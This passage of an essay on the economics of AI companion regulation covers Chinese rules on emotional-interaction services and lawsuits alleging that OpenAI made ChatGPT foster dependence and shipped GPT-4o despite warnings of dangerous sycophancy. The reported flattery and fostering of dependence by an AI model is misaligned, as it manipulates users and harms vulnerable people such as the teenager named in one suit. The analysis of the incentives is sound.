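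But the Chinese rules bind only services that offer continuing emotional interaction. If a companion app has to cut conversations short, its users may turn to games or short videos. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) wrote that an earlier draft of the rules could significantly raise compliance costs. If the final rules do the same, small companies will be hurt most, and the market could end up with fewer competitors.

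### Lawsuits against a single company

The risk of a lawsuit reduces the penalty for refusing to exploit users by making exploitation more expensive. In the advertising example, the flattering app earns about $10 million a year more than the honest one. A 10% chance each year of paying $100 million in damages would, on average, cancel that advantage.

Families and users have sued OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, alleged that OpenAI had designed the chatbot to make users psychologically dependent on it. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month and later denied responsibility for Raine's death. In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

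If the plaintiffs win, other AI companies may change their chatbots to avoid similar claims. Until then, the suits put pressure mainly on OpenAI. If it responds by making ChatGPT less agreeable, a smaller company that hasn't been sued can offer the flattery instead. A lawsuit can therefore make dishonesty more expensive for a company and also increase the number of users it loses to rivals by being honest.
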